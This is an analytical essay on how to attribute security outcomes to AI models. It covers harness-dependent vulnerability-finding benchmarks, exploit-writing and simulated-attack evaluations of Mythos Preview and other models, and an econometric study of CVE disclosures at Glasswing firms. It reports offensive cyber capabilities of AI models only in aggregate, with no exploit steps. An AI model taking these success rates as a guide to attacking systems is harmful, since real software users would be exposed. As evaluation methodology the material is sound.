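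After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model reported a vulnerability that was no longer there. A model that flags code as vulnerable this often will score well on any test made up only of vulnerable code.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much it helps a model to have the function chosen for it. Five models each got the whole file eight times and the single function eight times, with a plain instruction to find the vulnerability. The table shows how many of the eight runs met two conditions: the model's main finding identified the right function, and the model explained a key part of the flaw. For OpenBSD, explaining a key part meant explaining at least two of the flaw's three components.

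| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Narrowing the search raised Opus 4.6's successes from zero to eight. With the same narrowing, Gemini still failed on OpenBSD, though it named the right FreeBSD function every time. The benefit of target selection therefore depends on the model, as the benefit of the new harness did in the invented example.

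In *System Over Model*, Fort no longer picked the function himself. He used AISLE's nano-analyzer, which has a cheap model describe each file, search it for flaws, and then review each finding in several rounds. With this harness, GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw from the whole file in three of three runs, compared with two of eight in Semgrep's test. The harness probably explains a good part of the difference, but AISLE's prompts concentrate on memory errors in C, the two companies scored answers differently, and there were only eleven runs in total.

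GPT-OSS-20b was the smallest model in both of Fort's tests. When Fort gave it only the function, it never missed the real flaw, but it wrongly flagged the repaired function in all three runs. In nano-analyzer, it raised no false alarms in three runs on the repaired file, but it missed the real flaw in one of three runs. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes an outside attempt to repeat the result on about 50 files with two open models. Both seemed to miss the flaw until a rerun gave a different result, so a single run is a poor basis for calling a model incapable.

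AISLE then scanned about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. People checked the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants, and several were real bugs, including one that had been in the code for about 26 years. The model calls for this and AISLE's other tests cost less than $100, not counting the human review. Fort also concedes that such a simple scanner would probably miss many of the harder flaws that AISLE's full system has found. The scan shows that a weak model can find real bugs when it reads everything, but not how many of the bugs Mythos found would also turn up this way.

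Semgrep tested Mythos in August, but in a different harness from the other models. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) uses 144 known flaws of one type, in which a user can open somebody else's data by changing an identifier. Mythos found 20 of them, or 13.9%, against 23.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 38.2% for Claude Opus 5. Mythos ran in Anthropic's security product, which looks for many types of flaw at once. The others ran with Semgrep's standard prompt, and Semgrep used a different method to judge their answers. Semgrep also doesn't say which version of Mythos it tested. The low score could come from the model, the harness or the scoring, and Semgrep says it cannot separate the model from the harness.

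In Semgrep's tests, the share of flaws found varied nearly as much between models as between harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol's share varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses, which is the basis for Semgrep's headline conclusion that the harness matters more than the model. With the standard prompt, the best model found 5.7 times as many flaws as the worst (38.2% against 6.7%). Both ranges depend on which models and harnesses Semgrep included.

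### Several models in one harness

XBOW sells penetration tests in which its AI agents attack a customer's website to find weaknesses. Anthropic gave it early access to Mythos Preview. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports the model's results on XBOW's usual benchmark, which uses open-source web applications frozen at versions with known flaws and allows a model 80 actions to exploit each flaw. Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 did, and 55% fewer when both models could also read the source code.

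With the harness held fixed, Mythos was the best choice when the models were allowed equal numbers of actions, but not when they were allowed equal spending. Ziegler concludes that it often makes more sense to let GPT-5.5 work for longer.

A fixed harness can also suit one model better than another. When XBOW tested how well models judge whether a command is safe to run, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.1%, Opus 4.6 scored 81.2% and Mythos scored 77.8%, but XBOW had tuned the prompts for Haiku and not for the other two. XBOW also left Claude Opus 4.7 out of its main chart because that model interacts unusually with XBOW's system.

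*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how much the harness matters. It gave nine models 41 known bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Each model got the patch, the same six tools and 300 turns, with three attempts per bug. Lee and Brumley then repeated the tests with coaching, in which the harness sent reminders when a model got stuck, stopped early or was running out of turns. They had access to Mythos under an agreement with Anthropic, and Brumley also works for the bug bounty company Bugcrowd.

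The table counts the bugs for which a model built at least one basic component of an exploit inside V8, and the bugs for which it ran code of its choice.

| Model | Component, no coaching | Component, coaching | Own code, no coaching | Own code, coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 | 18 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

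Gemini is ahead of GPT-5.5 without coaching but far behind with it. Some of Gemini's drop comes from technical failures, which tripled in the coached runs and ended attempts early. Even so, testing the two models in only one of these harnesses would give the opposite ranking from testing them in the other.

The choice of harness matters much less for the gap between Mythos and the other models. GPT-5.5 exploited one bug to run its own code when it used OpenAI's Codex instead of the standard harness. Mythos did so with 16 bugs in the worse of its two settings. This is the clearest evidence that the model itself has a large effect, but it concerns writing exploits for known bugs, whereas a model had to find Mozilla's 271 bugs without anyone pointing them out.

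Each model had the same 300-turn limit, but an average Mythos attempt cost $204, against $51 for GPT-5.5. Lee and Brumley doubt that more turns would help the weaker models much, because those models' failed attempts did not cluster at the limit. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, warns that tests can miss a model's abilities if they end when the model stops on its own. The rule for ending an attempt is part of the harness, just as the tools are.

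Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a similar test that Anthropic ran on Firefox code. Each model got five attempts at each of 50 known bugs in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine. Mythos produced a working exploit in 181 of 250 attempts, and Opus 4.6 did so in two. The test compares the same two models in one harness on the same browser. But the harness removed the browser's sandbox, and every attempt started from a crash that somebody had already found, so the test doesn't fill the gap in Mozilla's account either.

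The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which does not sell a scanner, tested models on its simulated network attack for *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Over ten attempts each, Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Mythos was still improving when it reached the token limit.

Larger computing budgets helped both older and newer models in a separate study by AISI and the company Irregular, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* finds that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets. Testing with a small budget therefore tends to understate a new model's advantage.

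The same model name can refer to more than one version. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the version AISI tested first. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance in more than a third of such comparisons. But the later version also finished another simulation, which no model had completed before, so the improvement is probably real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* traces some of the public disagreement about Mythos to people discussing an earlier version.

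### Several models in one system

In May, Microsoft announced that a system codenamed MDASH had helped its researchers find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows. MDASH runs more than 100 specialised agents on several models. Some agents look for flaws, others argue for and against each finding, and others try to trigger the flaw. Microsoft writes in *Defense at AI speed* (2026), "The model is one input. The system is the product." Microsoft was preparing to offer the system to customers, so it had a commercial interest in persuading them of this.

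Even defining what one model contributes to such a system is hard. Suppose one model flags 100 possible flaws, of which 40 are real. A second model's counterarguments eliminate 50 false findings and 5 real ones, leaving 45 findings, of which 35 are real.

If staff have time to check everything, the second model lowers the number of confirmed flaws from 40 to 35. If they can check only 45 findings, they would confirm about 18 flaws without it (45 × 40%) and 35 with it. The model's effect is therefore minus 5 or plus 17, depending on how many findings staff can check. The effect would also differ if the company would otherwise use an older model in the same role rather than none.

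MDASH reproduced 88.45% of the flaws in CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, which put it about five points ahead of the next entry. It used models that anyone can buy, and Microsoft infers that the surrounding system contributed substantially. That may well be true, but showing it would require a score for the same models in a plain harness. Microsoft also reports that MDASH rediscovered 96% of 28 past flaws in one Windows component, and attributes this partly to an add-on for building the files needed to trigger them. The score without the add-on would show how much of the result came from Microsoft's knowledge of Windows.

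Microsoft says that switching to a new model for a comparison test takes a single configuration change. The company could therefore measure the effect of replacing one model in one role while keeping everything else the same. This effect is narrower than "the model's share", but it is clearly defined, and Microsoft would need to know it before paying for an upgrade.

### What a claim about a model should disclose

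If a company has already changed both its model and its harness, the most useful extra number is the old model's result in the new harness. To interpret that number, readers also need to know how the company ran the comparison.

| Detail to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact version of each model | Two versions of Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack in 3 and 6 of 10 attempts |
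| Tools, prompts and the model they were tuned for | XBOW had tuned its command-safety prompts for Haiku, which then beat Mythos |
| Code searched and how the company chose it | Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 8 successes on the OpenBSD flaw when it got only the right function |
| Tokens, money, number of runs and stopping rule | Mythos did best in XBOW's test with equal actions but not with equal spending |
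| Automatic tests and results on repaired code | Six models wrongly flagged a repaired function in 12 of 18 runs |
| People who guided the search, checked findings and wrote fixes | More than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox effort |
| Rules for confirming, matching and counting flaws | Three CVE records covered 316 Firefox bugs |
| Other models in the system and the role of each | A model that argues against findings can raise or lower the number of confirmed flaws |
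| Flaws that both the old and the new model found | Without the overlap, nobody can tell which finds depended on the new model |

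## Comparing firms with and without access to one model

Mozilla could still rerun Opus 4.6 in its April pipeline. Outsiders can't do that with Microsoft's or Apple's code, but they can count those firms' disclosures and compare the change with that at firms that never had Mythos Preview. Mosk makes this comparison between the 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM) and 267 Chinese firms. Disclosures at the Glasswing firms more than doubled relative to those at the Chinese firms. This relative increase is probably real, but the evidence that Mythos caused all of it is much weaker.

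### Difference-in-differences

Suppose firms that get access to a new model each disclose 30 flaws a month beforehand and 90 afterwards. Over the same months, firms without access go from 10 to 15 each.

| | Before | After | Change | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with the model | 30 | 90 | 60 | 3 times |
| Firms without it | 10 | 15 | 5 | 1.5 times |

Subtracting the second change from the first gives 60 − 5 = 55 extra flaws a month. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It removes the effects of anything fixed about a firm, such as the size of its code, and of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a new rule for all issuers.

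The method relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same number or by the same proportion had neither received the model. If both groups would have disclosed five more flaws, the firms with the model would have reached 35 without it, so the model added 55. If disclosures in both groups would have grown by half, those firms would have reached 45, so the model added 45 and doubled their disclosures. The two assumptions conflict whenever the groups start at different levels, so the analyst has to choose one.

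Equal growth rates are more plausible for firms of very different sizes. Taking logarithms turns growth rates into differences, as in log 3 − log 1.5 = log 2, or about 0.69. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a result in these *log points* converts it back to a ratio. Here e^0.69 is about 2, so disclosures doubled.

Two checks can expose a bad comparison. An *event study* estimates the gap between the groups for each month, relative to a reference month. If the gap was already widening before any firm had the model, the trends were not parallel. A *placebo launch* repeats the analysis as if access had begun on an earlier date. The estimated effect should be near zero, because no firm had the model then.

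Both checks use only past data. If a second AI tool reaches the same firms in the same month as the model, the comparison will pass both checks, but its estimate of the model's effect will include the second tool's effect.

### Mosk's equation and main result

Mosk estimates

log(1 + Nᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β × (Glasswingᵢ × Postₜ) + εᵢₜ

Nᵢₜ is the number of vulnerabilities that became public in month t in firm i's products. αᵢ captures each firm's usual level, δₜ captures whatever affects all firms in a month, and εᵢₜ is the remaining variation. Glasswingᵢ × Postₜ equals 1 for a launch partner from April 2026 and for IBM from May, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient of interest, β, is the difference-in-differences in log points.

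The data cover 280 firms over the 12 months from October 2025 to September 2026, for a total of 3,360 observations. Chinese firms are the comparison group because Anthropic's ban kept them out of Glasswing throughout. The ban has covered all majority-Chinese-owned companies since September 2025. The group includes 27 technology firms that Mosk identified by name, such as Huawei and Lenovo, and 240 other vendors.

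The estimate of β is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, Glasswing firms disclosed about 120% more than they would have had they followed the Chinese firms' trend. They averaged 29 disclosures a month before the launch, so this comes to about 36 more per firm, or roughly 470 for all 13.

| Version of the comparison | Estimate | Standard error | As a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.784 | 0.206 | 2.2 |
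| Poisson model, which uses the counts without logs | 1.136 | 0.294 | 3.1 |
| Without Anthropic | 0.862 | 0.206 | 2.4 |
| Data from January 2024, with a separate trend for Glasswing firms | 0.687 | 0.208 | 2.0 |
| Placebo launch one year earlier | −0.034 | 0.102 | 0.97 |
| Against 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | 0.339 | 0.199 | 1.4 |
| Mythos effect after allowing for Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.486 | 0.235 | 1.6 |

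No single firm accounts for the result. Leaving out one Glasswing firm at a time gives estimates from 0.691 (without Google) to 0.872 (without the Linux Foundation). The placebo estimate is close to zero and fairly precise, so a large jump every April is unlikely to explain the result.

The event study uses February 2026 as its reference month because launch partners were already using the model in March. Three to six months before access, the gap was between −0.48 and 0.03. Differences of that size would arise by chance about one time in five. The gap was 0.36 in the month before access, 0.24 and 0.52 in the first two months of access, and between 0.48 and 1.06 after that. The timing is consistent with an effect of Mythos, although the largest gaps came after other models had also been released.

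Old reports that firms had held back don't explain the increase. At Glasswing firms, the number of flaws that waited more than 90 days between reservation and publication hardly changed relative to Chinese firms, and the median wait fell from 75 days to 22. High-impact flaws rose to about 2.5 times their expected number, so the increase wasn't mainly in trivial ones.

### Small firms and the logarithm of one plus a count

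The average Glasswing firm went from 29 disclosures a month to 116, four times as many. The main estimate is much lower, partly because it gives each firm equal weight, so JPMorganChase, which had no published vulnerabilities in the whole period, counts as much as Microsoft. The Poisson model's estimate depends mostly on the firms with the most disclosures. From June to September, Microsoft and Google accounted for two thirds of the Glasswing total.

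| Disclosures per month | Group in the study | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Glasswing | 99.6 | 177.5 | 592.2 |
| Google | Glasswing | 70.0 | 267.0 | 671.0 |
| IBM | Glasswing | 47.7 | 49.0 | 243.8 |
| Linux Foundation | Glasswing | 8.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Tenda | Chinese | 41.5 | 49.0 | 29.8 |
| Huawei | Chinese | 18.6 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
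| Oracle | Other non-Chinese | 27.9 | 67.0 | 718.5 |
| Adobe | Other non-Chinese | 64.1 | 52.5 | 143.8 |
| Intel | Other non-Chinese | 25.5 | 13.0 | 17.8 |

The equation has a more serious problem. Zero has no logarithm, so Mosk adds 1 to every count. That barely matters for Microsoft, but the average Chinese firm had only 0.589 disclosures a month. Suppose disclosures doubled everywhere and access had no effect. At the two groups' averages, the changes would be:

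- Glasswing firms: log(1 + 58.3) − log(1 + 29.2) = 0.68
- Chinese firms: log(1 + 1.178) − log(1 + 0.589) = 0.32

The difference is 0.36, which looks like a 43% increase even though the model had no effect. A related problem arises when a treatment changes how often the outcome is zero. *Logs with zeros?* (2022) proves that the estimated effect on log(1 + Y) can then take any size, depending on the units. Counting flaws in thousands would shrink the estimate towards zero. Such an estimate is therefore not a true percentage.

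Mosk's finding probably holds, because the size of the false gap depends on how much growth the two groups share. Chinese disclosures rose 23%, from 157 a month in the six months before the launch to 193 in the six months after. The same calculation with 23% growth instead of a doubling gives a false gap of only about 0.12. Subtracting that from 0.784 still leaves nearly a doubling.

Using only the 27 named Chinese firms also helps. They averaged five disclosures a month, so a worldwide doubling would create a false gap of about 0.07. With this smaller group, the estimated increase is still about 90%.

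The Poisson model avoids the problem because it doesn't add 1. Glasswing disclosures grew by a factor of 4.0 and Chinese disclosures by a factor of 1.23, a ratio of about 3.2, which is close to the model's 3.1. The direction of the finding is therefore secure, but "about 120%" is one of several reasonable estimates of the effect's size.

### Whether Chinese firms are a good stand-in

Five vendors, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the Chinese group's vulnerabilities. Before the launch, only 0.2% of the group's vulnerabilities were credited to the vendor's own team, compared with 13% at Glasswing firms. The Chinese counts therefore mostly reflect how hard outsiders search a few companies' products, which makes them a weak guide to how many flaws Microsoft's staff would have found without Mythos.

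Disclosure rules differ too. Since September 2021, vendors in China have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not share details with foreign organisations other than the vendor. Those rules can't explain a change in 2026 unless the authorities tightened them. Mosk looked for signs of tightening and found none. After the launch, Chinese vendors assigned 62 identifiers a month, up from 46, and independent issuers such as VulDB still accounted for just over 60% of Chinese vulnerabilities. The authorities could still have kept some flaws out of every database, which public data wouldn't show.

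A smaller problem comes from VulDB, which is outside China and issues 44% of the identifiers for Chinese firms' CVEs. Before the launch, it issued an average of about 70 a month for Chinese products. It issued 172 in April, 85 in May, 34 in June and 18 in July, before recovering in August. Some of the widening gap in June and July could therefore be due to VulDB issuing fewer identifiers. The six-month average doesn't show this dip because April was unusually high.

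### How much of the rise belongs to Mythos

The Chinese firms lacked every leading American model, not just Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had never built Mythos, Microsoft and Google could still have used Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 rather than DeepSeek. Attributing the whole difference between the two groups to Mythos therefore overstates its effect by whatever those models added.

**Allowing for Opus 4.6.** Mosk tries to separate the effect of Mythos from that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, by adding a second indicator that switches on for Glasswing firms in February. The Mythos estimate falls from 0.784 to 0.486, and the February estimate is 0.452. In the Poisson version, the Mythos estimate is 1.035 and the February estimate is only 0.179. If the Glasswing firms also get their own trend from January 2024, the log estimate for Mythos is 0.438 (standard error 0.238), which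 is no longer significant at the 5% level.

These estimates do not separate the effects of the two models. The indicators differ only in February and March, and launch partners were already using Mythos in March, so the February indicator probably picks up some of Mythos's effect. Opus 4.6 can also hardly explain many of the CVE records from February, because the typical flaw's CVE ID had been reserved more than two months earlier. The February estimate may well reflect other changes that winter. The test also can't remove the effects of American models that came out after the launch.

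**Who found the flaws.** If Mythos caused the whole rise, most of the extra flaws should come from people who had it. Mosk's averages per Glasswing firm and month show a more mixed picture:

| Finder | Before access | After access | Growth | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own team | 3.9 | 31.9 | 8.1 times | 32% |
| Outside people and organisations | 17.9 | 54.0 | 3.0 times | 42% |
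| Unknown | 7.3 | 29.7 | 4.1 times | 26% |
| All | 29.2 | 115.5 | 4.0 times | 100% |

Some outsiders may have had access to Mythos, because the category can include Anthropic's researchers or staff from other Glasswing firms. But reports from unaffiliated individuals also tripled, from 10.9 to 32.8, and few of them could have had access. Over nearly the same period, independent researchers found only about a quarter more vulnerabilities in Chinese products. So part of the gap between American and Chinese firms comes from outsiders who searched American code with other tools.

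Access could still have contributed indirectly, for example if vendors used Mythos to check outside reports faster, but this alone seems unlikely to have tripled the number of those reports. Newcomers are a simpler explanation, because finds credited only to researchers with no credits in 2024 quadrupled.

Staff at the Glasswing firms had Mythos while most outsiders did not, so comparing internal finds with outside reports gives a rough estimate of the model's effect. If internal finds had tripled, as outside reports did, the average firm would have published about 12 of them a month instead of 32. The other 20 make up 23% of the total rise of 86. Some of those 20 may instead be due to firms hiring people, buying more computing or crediting their staff more often. The estimate also leaves out any Mythos finds among the flaws with no named finder.

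The eightfold rise in internal finds is Mosk's best evidence that Mythos had an effect, since the people with access to it increased their output far more than anyone else. The comparison with Chinese firms adds little. Those firms had practically no credited internal finds before the launch, so this part of the study is close to a before-and-after comparison.

Anthropic's ban on Chinese firms predates Mythos, so their lack of access does not reflect how many flaws they expected to find. This removes a common source of bias, which arises when the organisations keenest on a tool adopt it first. But Anthropic chose the launch partners, and large American software makers differ from Chinese router makers in many ways besides access to Mythos.

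Mosk also points to the gap in ability between Mythos Preview and other models. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5, 38.1 for Opus 4.8 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model. But ExploitBench tests exploit writing, whereas the study counts discovered flaws. Epoch AI found no public benchmark that still separates the best models at discovering flaws. It considers the practical advance in discovery unclear, because Glasswing's credits probably caused a surge in spending on searches.

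Cloudflare's experience supports that distinction. *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company ran Mythos and other models in the same harness on its own code. The other models found "a fair number" of the same bugs, but Mythos stood out at combining minor bugs into a serious attack and proving that it worked. A firm with only the other models would have found some of the same flaws, though perhaps with more false alarms and more staff time.

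The period after April also covers more than one Mythos model. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Epoch AI rates it modestly better than the earlier model on cyber benchmarks. If Glasswing firms switched to Mythos 5, the summer figures also include vulnerabilities found with it.

### Oracle and other contaminated comparisons

Large firms outside China can use the same public models as the Glasswing firms, so they seem a better comparison. Mosk compares the Glasswing firms with 26 such firms and estimates an effect of 0.339, or about 40% more disclosures. The 95% interval is roughly −0.05 to 0.73, so the result is consistent with anything from a slight fall to a doubling.

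The estimates of 0.339 and 0.784 cover different months, so comparing them doesn't show that Mythos caused less than half of the effect and public tools the rest. The non-Chinese comparison stops in May, before the June expansion. The gap with Chinese firms was also small by then, at 0.24 and 0.52 in the first two months of access. A fair test would end both comparisons in May.

Several of the 26 firms also had Mythos by then. The launch announcement gave access to more than 40 organisations without naming them, and some of the comparison firms later said they had it:

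- Oracle announced that it had Mythos Preview and OpenAI's most capable models. Its April database updates already contained fixes for flaws found with both companies' models.
- Zscaler (2026), a security firm, announced its access on 21 April.
- Cloudflare wrote on 18 May that it had joined a few weeks earlier and had scanned more than fifty of its code repositories.
- Okta, which sells login software, had joined by 27 May, according to an editor's note in Peri (2026), *What Anthropic's Mythos means for identity security*.

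Four of the five banks in the group were also testing the model by 10 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos as US Urges* (2026). *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (techpartner.news) reports that Morgan Stanley's chief executive later confirmed his bank's access. These banks barely affect the estimate because they had no published vulnerabilities in the period.

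Treating firms with the model as if they lacked it usually makes the model's effect look smaller. How much smaller depends on how much those firms' disclosures changed by May. If Oracle's average rose by two log points, roughly a sevenfold increase, that would raise the average of the 26 firms by 2 ÷ 26, or about 0.08. Counting Oracle as a firm without the model therefore matters, but it can't by itself account for the difference between 0.339 and 0.784.

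Oracle's disclosures rose from 28 a month before the launch to 719 from June to September, a larger proportional rise than at any of Glasswing's launch partners. Oracle was not on the list of launch partners, but it had access to Mythos, and in May Anthropic cited Oracle's faster bug-fixing among Glasswing's early results. Anyone who relied on that list might wrongly conclude that a firm could achieve such growth without the model.

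The July release accounts for about half of Oracle's total for those four months. Outside researchers received credit for only a few dozen of the flaws it fixed, so SecurityWeek's *Oracle Patches Over 1,400 Vulnerabilities With Quarterly Security Updates* (2026) infers that Oracle found most of them itself, probably with AI. Some of those finds may be due to OpenAI's models, which Oracle also used.

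### Thirteen firms and imperfect trends

The study has 3,360 observations but only 13 firms with access. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, warn that standard methods can be unreliable when few units are treated, even in a large sample. With so few firms, unusual months at two or three of them can look like an effect of access.

Mosk therefore also uses a method by the econometricians Ibragimov and Müller, which estimates the effect separately for each Glasswing firm and then tests whether the 13 estimates average zero. The average is 0.785, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 1.23, or an increase of between 40% and 240%. If access had no effect, the chance of an average this large would be about 0.2%. Most of the other methods Mosk tries agree, but one of the twelve gives an interval from −0.20 to 1.08. That interval includes zero, which is hard to reconcile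 with the method's listed p-value of 0.0000, and Mosk does not explain the discrepancy.

None of these methods helps if something else affected all 13 firms at once. For example, a new OpenAI model that every large American vendor adopted in May would raise all 13 estimates, and the test would count them as 13 separate pieces of evidence for Mythos.

Analysts can also ask how badly parallel trends would have to fail before the result disappeared. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) notes that guides to the method now recommend this step. The economists Rambachan and Roth proposed a common version. Let δ be the amount by which the two groups' trends would have differed without the model. As *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) sets out the rule, the analyst assumes that

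|δ after access| ≤ M × (largest |δ| before access)

Setting M = 0 means assuming exactly parallel trends, while M = 1 allows a departure from them after access as large as the largest one before it. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) recommends this approach because it shows what a reader must assume to accept the conclusion.

Mosk does not report such an analysis, but a rough one is possible from the event study. The largest gap before access was 0.48. With M = 1, the effect in the first month of access lies between 0.24 − 0.48 = −0.24 and 0.24 + 0.48 = 0.72, so it could be zero. In the strongest month, it lies between 0.58 and 1.54. The range first includes zero at M = 0.5 for the first month and at M = 2.2 for the strongest month. A full analysis would widen these ranges to allow for sampling error.

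The later effect therefore holds even if the earlier irregularities repeat. It might not hold under a much larger disturbance, and there is good reason to expect one because several strong American models arrived in one spring. An analyst can't use past months to determine which value of M is right for a period with no precedent.

### Researchers who searched other firms' code

If Mythos finds the easy flaws in Microsoft's code first, an outside researcher might start searching another company's code instead. If that company is in the comparison group, the flaws the researcher finds there would raise its count and make Mythos look less effective than it was. This is *interference*, in which one organisation's access changes the results in the comparison group.

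Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for at least one flaw in 2024, measured the share of each researcher's 2024 flaws that were in Glasswing firms' code, and tracked their finds from January 2025 to September 2026. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing code reported 57% fewer flaws there, relative to those who had never worked on it. By the same comparison, they reported about 2.4 times as many flaws in other non-Chinese firms' code and were just as likely to be active.

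The 57% describes a difference between researchers, and most of the growth came from newcomers, so it does not contradict the tripling of outside reports. But it is weaker evidence of displacement than it first appears. Researchers who had an unusually good 2024 in Microsoft's code would tend to find less there later anyway. The monthly estimates were already drifting down in 2025, and the move to other code sped up only after June. Changes to bug bounties could also have driven researchers away. Microsoft-owned GitHub halved its public rates in July.

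Even if the displacement is real, it is too small to change the main result. The 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on Glasswing code averaged 0.020 finds a month elsewhere before the launch. Multiplying that rate by 2.4 adds about 28 finds a month for the group, spread over thousands of vendors. Chinese disclosures rose by 36 a month in total. If displaced researchers had found all 36, the ratio calculated by hand above would rise from 3.2 to 4.0.

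Knowledge can spread between the groups too. Anthropic made its scanning tools available to qualifying customers, and Cisco published the specification for a system like its own. If comparison firms copied these methods, Mythos would again look less effective. *Big Wins, Small Net Gains* (2025), a study of new industries in Puerto Rico, faces similar spillovers. It treats the sensitivity analysis as a joint test of parallel trends and the researcher's assumptions about who affects whom. Mosk's main equation leaves out spillovers by treating every Chinese firm as unaffected.

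### Fixes and attacks

More disclosures did not noticeably slow repairs. Mosk uses 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative reported to vendors, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% at Glasswing firms. The sample includes only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed. Partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws by late May, most of them still secret, and repairs to the secret ones may have been slow.

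According to the study's abstract, frontier AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. The evidence on attacks is more limited. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. Relative to the 26 non-Chinese firms, the share exploited within three months also fell by about two thirds, from 1.9%.

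The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change significantly. Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. This suggests *dilution*, meaning that the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers were not using, so exploited flaws became a smaller share of the total.

For example, 6.5 exploited flaws out of 342 disclosures is 1.9%. If disclosures rise by two thirds to 570 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls by 40% to 1.1%, although customers face just as many attacks. The estimated fall was larger than 40%, but 40% is well within its margin of error.

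Mosk acknowledges that the share of zero-days, flaws already under attack when they become public, is especially prone to dilution. Vendors often learn of a zero-day because somebody detects an attack, while scans mostly find flaws that nobody is exploiting. Adding thousands of flaws found by scanning will therefore lower the zero-day share almost automatically. Better defence should reduce the number of zero-days, but that number did not fall measurably.

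It might have been too early to see a fall, since attackers had probably developed many of the zero-days of mid-2026 before the launch. The counts are also imprecise. Mosk writes that they rule out a doubling of attacks. This is true for exploitation within three months, where the upper limit is an increase of about 40%. But for exploitation within one month, the 95% interval reaches 2.6 times the expected number, so a doubling remains possible.

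The Chinese firms are a particularly poor comparison for exploitation. Evidence of an attack typically appears 175 days after disclosure for their products and on the day of disclosure for Glasswing firms' products. In the twelve months around the launch, eight vulnerabilities in Chinese firms' products had evidence of exploitation within three months, against 59 in Glasswing firms' products. The comparison with large non-Chinese firms is better for exploitation, but it includes the contaminated firms and ends in May.

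### The estimand the study supports

Mosk describes the main result as the effect of access to Mythos Preview relative to firms that had other AI tools, and considers this the relevant counterfactual for what a frontier model adds. It is the wrong counterfactual for the Glasswing firms, because their alternative to Mythos Preview was a choice of American models that Chinese firms could not use.

In the form of the earlier template, the data support this claim:

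The study compares two situations for the 13 Glasswing firms. In one, they have early access to Mythos Preview, along with the credits, attention and other American AI tools available to them. In the other, they have the tools available to Chinese firms. The study estimates the average effect across the firms on log(1 + the number of vulnerabilities published in a month), from April 2026 (May for IBM) to September 2026. It does not hold staff, spending or reporting practices fixed.

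Even this assumes that the two groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate if both had had only the tools available in China. Crediting Mythos alone also requires assuming that the other American tools and the extra spending would have added nothing at the Glasswing firms, which is hard to believe given that reports from outside researchers tripled. For a firm already using Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the marginal uplift from Mythos is probably smaller than 120%, but a comparison with firms that had neither model cannot show how much smaller.

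## Separating tools that were adopted together

By mid-May 2026, Palo Alto Networks was using Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Its disclosure counts can show that something changed that spring, but not which of the three tools caused the change. Data from more firms would not separate the tools' effects if those firms had all adopted the same tools at the same time.

### Two tools, one adoption date

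Let A equal 1 for a firm that uses Mythos Preview in a given month and 0 for a firm that does not. Let B do the same for a rival tool, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber. The average number of flaws a firm finds is then

Y = n + aA + bB + cAB

Here n is the number it would find with neither tool, a is what Mythos Preview adds on its own, and b is what the rival adds on its own. The interaction c is negative if the tools find many of the same flaws and positive if each makes the other more useful. In the earlier example, where one tool finds 300 flaws, the other finds 240, and 180 are found by both, c is −180.

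If every firm adopts both tools on the same date, A and B are always equal. Since both are either 0 or 1, AB equals A as well, and the equation shrinks to

Y = n + (a + b + c)A

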